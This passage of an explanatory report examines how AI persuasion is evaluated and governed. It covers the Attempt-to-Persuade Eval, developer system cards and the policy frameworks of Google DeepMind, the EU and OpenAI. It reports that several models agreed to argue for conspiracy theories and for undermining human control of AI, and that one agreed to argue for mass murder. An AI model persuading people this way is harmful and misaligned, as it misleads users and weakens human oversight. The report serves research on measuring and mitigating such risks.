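The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. Its 600 statements, from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), fall into six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as joining a terrorist group. The model under test is instructed to persuade a simulated user who disagrees, and an evaluator model classifies each message as an attempt at persuasion or not. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the test, uses GPT-4o by default for both the user and the evaluator.

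The test counts a clumsy attempt at persuasion the same as a brilliant one, so it can't measure how dangerous a message is. But it avoids the main weakness of simulated persuadees, because the score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user is persuaded.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported the latest results in February 2026, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics, but complied with at least 80% of requests about conspiracy theories or undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder and child sexual abuse, whereas the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of the clearly harmful ones.

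Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics when set to reason briefly and on about 25% when set to reason at length. When two sentences were removed from the instructions, including one that told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, the rate was 75%. A single willingness figure therefore describes a model under particular settings. All three models are also older than the GPT and Claude models in the nine-test comparison.

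Willingness in this sense differs from the propensity that Akbulut and colleagues measured. A model could agree to argue for a harmful act but use calm reasons and no manipulative cues, or it could use guilt and false urgency to sell a harmless supplement.

### How developers report persuasion

Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers both propensity and efficacy. Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a study with 610 people found no significant difference in how far the two models changed beliefs or behaviour. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation.

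Kowal and colleagues object that the study was too small to be very reassuring, since the estimated odds of changing sides more than doubled from one model to the next. A rough calculation supports their objection. It assumes that each model had its own 610 participants, that half of them started on the other side, and that they changed sides about as often as people did in the later policy trials. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two models' effects would then extend by a factor of about two in each direction, so the study could easily have missed even a true doubling. The study is better evidence that the model outperformed flip cards, which it did on most measures.

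The same report describes an outside test that found a low rate of overtly harmful responses to about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalization. Kowal and colleagues found that the same model almost always complied. The two tests used different prompts and definitions of harm, so both results could be correct.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, relies on MakeMeSay alone. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against an older xAI model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI gives no number of games, so the decline may be due to chance. The company measured performance before adding safeguards, which makes refusals a less likely reason for the low score.

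xAI infers that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it does badly on a particularly simple test of manipulation. But the nine-test comparison gives little reason to expect that failure at one task carries over to others. MakeMeSay's ranking of models correlated at only 0.52 with the average ranking from the other tests. It also rewards hiding a codeword, which a chatbot doesn't need to do when it changes someone's opinion by listing facts.

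## Which factors count as dangerous capability

A low score on a codeword game is reassuring only if hiding codewords resembles the danger that a developer wants to rule out. Google DeepMind, the European Union and OpenAI all describe persuasion as a danger in official documents, but they disagree on what makes it dangerous and when to test for it.

### How the official texts draw the line

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably result in severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this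 level in September 2025, and the April 2026 version still labels it exploratory.

The levels apply to "models or systems", and Google DeepMind tries to test the systems that people will probably build with a model as well as the model alone. The levels therefore do not automatically exclude the interface. Google DeepMind recommends against very costly security for a model at the manipulation level, because harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself.

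The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to a summary by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that need particular attention under the code, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Companies that sign the code must write scenarios for how each could happen. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

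Akbulut and colleagues read both the Act and the code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) objects that the code's wording is too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation.

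OpenAI has changed its position. In December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it in April 2025 and set five criteria for tracking a capability:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
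- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones they fail. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for identifying AI content. Its usage rules ban political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations that use its products.

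Severity is probably the main obstacle. A manipulated election might kill nobody and have no clear financial cost, so a definition based on deaths and dollars could miss it. The last criterion is less of an obstacle than it looks, because nobody can take back a vote, although most changes of opinion do fade within months, which supports OpenAI. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that OpenAI treats the risks of persuasion as "mundane and reversible", and that they may not stay that way. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

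The main change since then came in May 2026 with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often suits this risk better than testing it beforehand.

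Monitoring can reveal a campaign spread across thousands of accounts, which no test of single conversations would show. However, it starts only after the public has access to a model, and OpenAI can't monitor one that someone runs on their own computers.

OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise that framework, but the planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. That version's definition of long-range autonomy, a capability OpenAI studies but does not track, does include one form of persuasion: tricking people where an attack requires it.

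### Counting the total effect

One option is to count everything the deployed system does to people, on the grounds that someone who misuses the model can use its interface too. If a chat window lets a model send 300 words instantly, a scammer can use that window as well, and the victim is harmed just as much even if part of the effect comes from the software around the model.

Typed chat is also a normal setting for political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on WhatsApp. For the risks it does track, OpenAI already tests something close to the whole system a misuser would have, using a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available software around it.

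The best objection is that a trial's total includes something misusers don't get: a person paid to stay until the end. Outside a study, roughly,

average shift per person contacted = share who hold the conversation × shift per conversation.

Suppose 2% of the people a campaign messages hold a full conversation with its chatbot, and each conversation shifts opinion by 14 points. The average shift among everyone messaged is 0.02 × 14 = 0.28 points. In a paid trial, close to 100% of participants hold the full conversation, so the same chatbot appears to have nearly 50 times the effect. A developer could also lower the measured effect by testing its model in an unusually slow or cramped chat window.

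Testers can still measure the total effect, but with the most persuasive interface that a misuser could plausibly build, and separately estimate how many people would engage with it. This answers the objection in principle, though few studies estimate engagement. The low average also doesn't make the campaign harmless. If the 2% are lonely pensioners and the goal is to take their savings, the effect on them matters more than the average.

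### Counting only what the model adds

A stricter approach counts only the persuasive effect that remains after removing the effects of length, speed and test conditions. The strongest argument for it is that capability thresholds are meant to help a developer decide whether to release a model and how carefully to guard it against theft. If every chatbot of the past three years could produce long, instant replies, holding back the newest one would not protect anybody from such replies.

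Both companies partly accept this reasoning. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI requires that a harm be new, which excludes harms people could already cause.

The result of this subtraction depends on whom the AI is compared with. An AI held to human length and speed only tied with coached elite debaters, who had done about 16 hours of paid research and seven hours of live practice. The same slowed AI was still about 5 points more persuasive than ordinary crowd workers (roughly 9.7 against 4.7), though the two figures come from separate studies. It would give a misuser who could never hire a champion debater the equivalent of one, which meets OpenAI's criterion of newness.

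The best objection is that the effects of length and speed can't be separated from the model's ability in this way. Computers could fill a screen with text instantly decades ago, but that text would have persuaded nobody. A long reply helps because the model can fill it with relevant claims. The benefit depends on the model's ability and the length of the reply together, so neither has a separate effect that could be subtracted.

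Equal length limits and delays make sense when researchers rank models, since otherwise a wordier model could look more capable than it is. When they assess whether a model is dangerous, it makes more sense to subtract only the effects that would disappear outside the study, such as the effect of paying participants for their attention.

### Counting the means of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) focuses on how the influence works, whereas the other two approaches would treat a false promise and an accurate statistic alike if they were equally persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues, who build on that paper, separate two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a persuader tries to get around someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is against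 the person's interests.

In the strongest version of this approach, accurate argument is not a danger, however effective it is. Someone who changes their mind because relevant evidence withstood their scrutiny has used their judgement. A limit on effective argument would also restrict chatbots that debunk conspiracy theories or answer parents' questions about vaccines. The approach also has a practical advantage, because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, but they can look for manipulative tactics in a model's replies before release. Akbulut and colleagues do not go so far as to call rational persuasion harmless, and they leave open when it might do damage.

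King, writing for the public, defines beneficial persuasion as using facts to help people choose in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Each definition specifies both the means and the outcome, so neither covers using facts to lead people to harmful choices or exploiting vulnerabilities to lead them to beneficial ones.

| | The choice serves the person | The choice harms the person |
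|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | Beneficial persuasion | A saver hears a fund's true past returns but not its fees |
| Exploiting a vulnerability | Exaggerated fear makes a smoker quit | Harmful manipulation |

The saver's case is the best objection to judging by means alone, because every statement was true and the saver reasoned correctly from them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry that a political campaign with the most capable AI could defeat a rival with the stronger case. Access to AI would then decide the outcome, even if every claim the campaign made was accurate.

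Defenders can reply that selecting which facts to present is also a means of influence, and Breakey's account could class the hidden fees as manipulation. But a tester would then have to know what the model left out, which is much harder than spotting a threat or a false deadline. The reply also doesn't address unequal access. A campaign may argue honestly, as everyone expects campaigns to, and still win because its opponents can't afford the same system. Giving both sides an AI would help only if voters heard from both.

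Judging persuasion by the methods it uses is most useful for choosing a remedy, such as training a model not to invent deadlines. It is less useful for estimating danger, because the same accurate, well-chosen facts can help one person and lead another to lose their savings.

### Four questions about each factor

A more practical approach is to ask four questions about every factor. The first is whether its effect persists when the interface changes. If it doesn't, redesigning the product may be enough. The second is whether a misuser can easily add it. If so, leaving it out of the official app gives little protection, and tests should include it. The third is whether it works outside a paid study. The fourth is whether it leads people to worse beliefs or choices. Without this question, a chatbot that talks people out of a harmful diet would seem as dangerous as one that talks them into it.

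In the table, T marks an answer that rests on a randomized trial with people, and I marks an inference from related evidence or from how chatbots work. The final column is always an inference, because measuring an effect in a trial doesn't settle what should count as dangerous.

| Factor | Survives a new interface? | Cheap to add? | Works outside a paid study? | Worse beliefs or choices? | Classification |
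|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim density | Partly (T) | Yes (T) | Probably (I) | Depends on the goal (T) | Model capability |
| False claims | Yes (I) | Yes, without safeguards (I) | Unknown | Yes (I) | Model capability |
| Speed | In text, less in speech (I) | Yes (I) | Unknown | Unknown | Capability in text channels |
| Length | Where there is room (I) | Yes (I) | Unknown | Possibly (T) | Capability where there is room |
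| Warmth | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | Unknown | Possibly (I) | Not a danger by itself so far |
| Confidence | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | Unknown | Possibly (T) | Model capability if unjustified |
| Persistence | If the AI can write again (I) | Yes (I) | Little so far (T) | Unknown | Mainly the product |
| Perceived devotion | Unknown | No (I) | Unknown | Possibly (T) | Model and product together |
| Memory | No (I) | Yes (I) | Unknown | Unknown | Interface |
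| Identity labels | No (I) | Yes (I) | Unknown | Depends what they hide (I) | Interface |

Claim density is the factor with the best evidence and the hardest to restrict, because the ability to pack many claims into an argument can be used to promote a conspiracy theory or to debunk one. Training a model to argue less well would remove the benefit along with the danger. Safeguards that limit how people may use this ability are more promising.

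False claims count as dangerous capability for a different reason. They may add little to a model's measured persuasive effect, but they leave anyone who believes them worse informed. Ranking models by persuasive effect alone would miss that harm. Confident wording can do similar harm when it is unjustified, because it may discourage people from looking for errors.

Warmth has shown no reliable persuasive effect in short trials. Training a model to be warm may also make it less accurate, though this is disputed. If it does, the harm comes from the errors.

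Memory and persistence are features of the interface, but they may be harmful. A misuser can add them to almost any model with a file of notes about each person and a timer that sends another message the next morning. Withholding a particular model would therefore not keep a misuser from using them, but tests should still include both. For memory in particular, the evidence of an effect is thin.

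Identity labels are equally easy to remove, but here regulators can require a company to disclose what its chatbot is for. That disclosure seems to protect people better than a label that only identifies the chatbot as an AI.

Perceived devotion is the only factor that someone misusing a model can't create through instructions alone. Telling a model to seem caring is easy, but users also have to keep coming back for weeks. A company with a popular companion app already has such users, so the provider itself may be the most likely source of harm. Google DeepMind's manipulation level fits this case poorly because it addresses misuse, which the company defines as threat actors using deployed or stolen models to cause harm. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it committed to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being.

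### Speed

Speed is the hardest factor to classify because a rule can slow a chatbot without changing the model, but the model can write fast in any text channel. Speed also combines how soon each reply arrives, how much text fits into a conversation and how many conversations one system can hold at once.

The trial evidence concerns the first two. Together, human-like limits on delay and length made the AI about 4 points less persuasive, probably mostly because its messages were shorter. A rule that made people wait 90 seconds for the same 300 words might therefore achieve very little.

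Neither limit reduces the number of conversations. While one person waits for a reply, the computer can write to thousands of others. A human workforce has no such advantage. One million conversations of 14 minutes each take about 233,000 hours. At the hourly rates Hackenburg and colleagues paid, before bonuses, that comes to

- £2.8 million for ordinary crowd workers, at £12 an hour;
- £7.0 million for elite debaters, at £30 an hour;
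- £32.7 million for professional canvassers, at £140 an hour.

People can also text several voters at once, so a real campaign might pay less. But no campaign could find enough champion debaters at any price. Even under a strict speed limit, someone misusing the AI would get about twice the persuasive effect of the crowd workers without paying wages.

A speed limit's usefulness also depends on where it applies. A limit in the official app would not affect a misuser who rents the model for their own software. The developer could slow that service too, but this would also slow it for everyone else who relies on it, such as programmers and translators. The developer cannot control the speed of a downloaded model. A messaging company could instead limit how much each account sends, whichever model or person wrote the text, although a misuser could open more accounts.

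Speed should therefore count as part of the capability wherever a misuser can reach people by text. This is an inference, since trial evidence covers only the combined effect of the limits. The most useful test report would give the effect at full speed, which estimates the danger in an open chat, and the effect at human length and speed, which comes closer to the danger in channels with tight limits.

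The 4-point difference between them may not apply to phone calls. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, counting time spent reading and thinking, while people speak at around 150. A human canvasser can deliver several times as much information by phone as in a typed chat, and an AI can't speak much faster than a person and still be understood.
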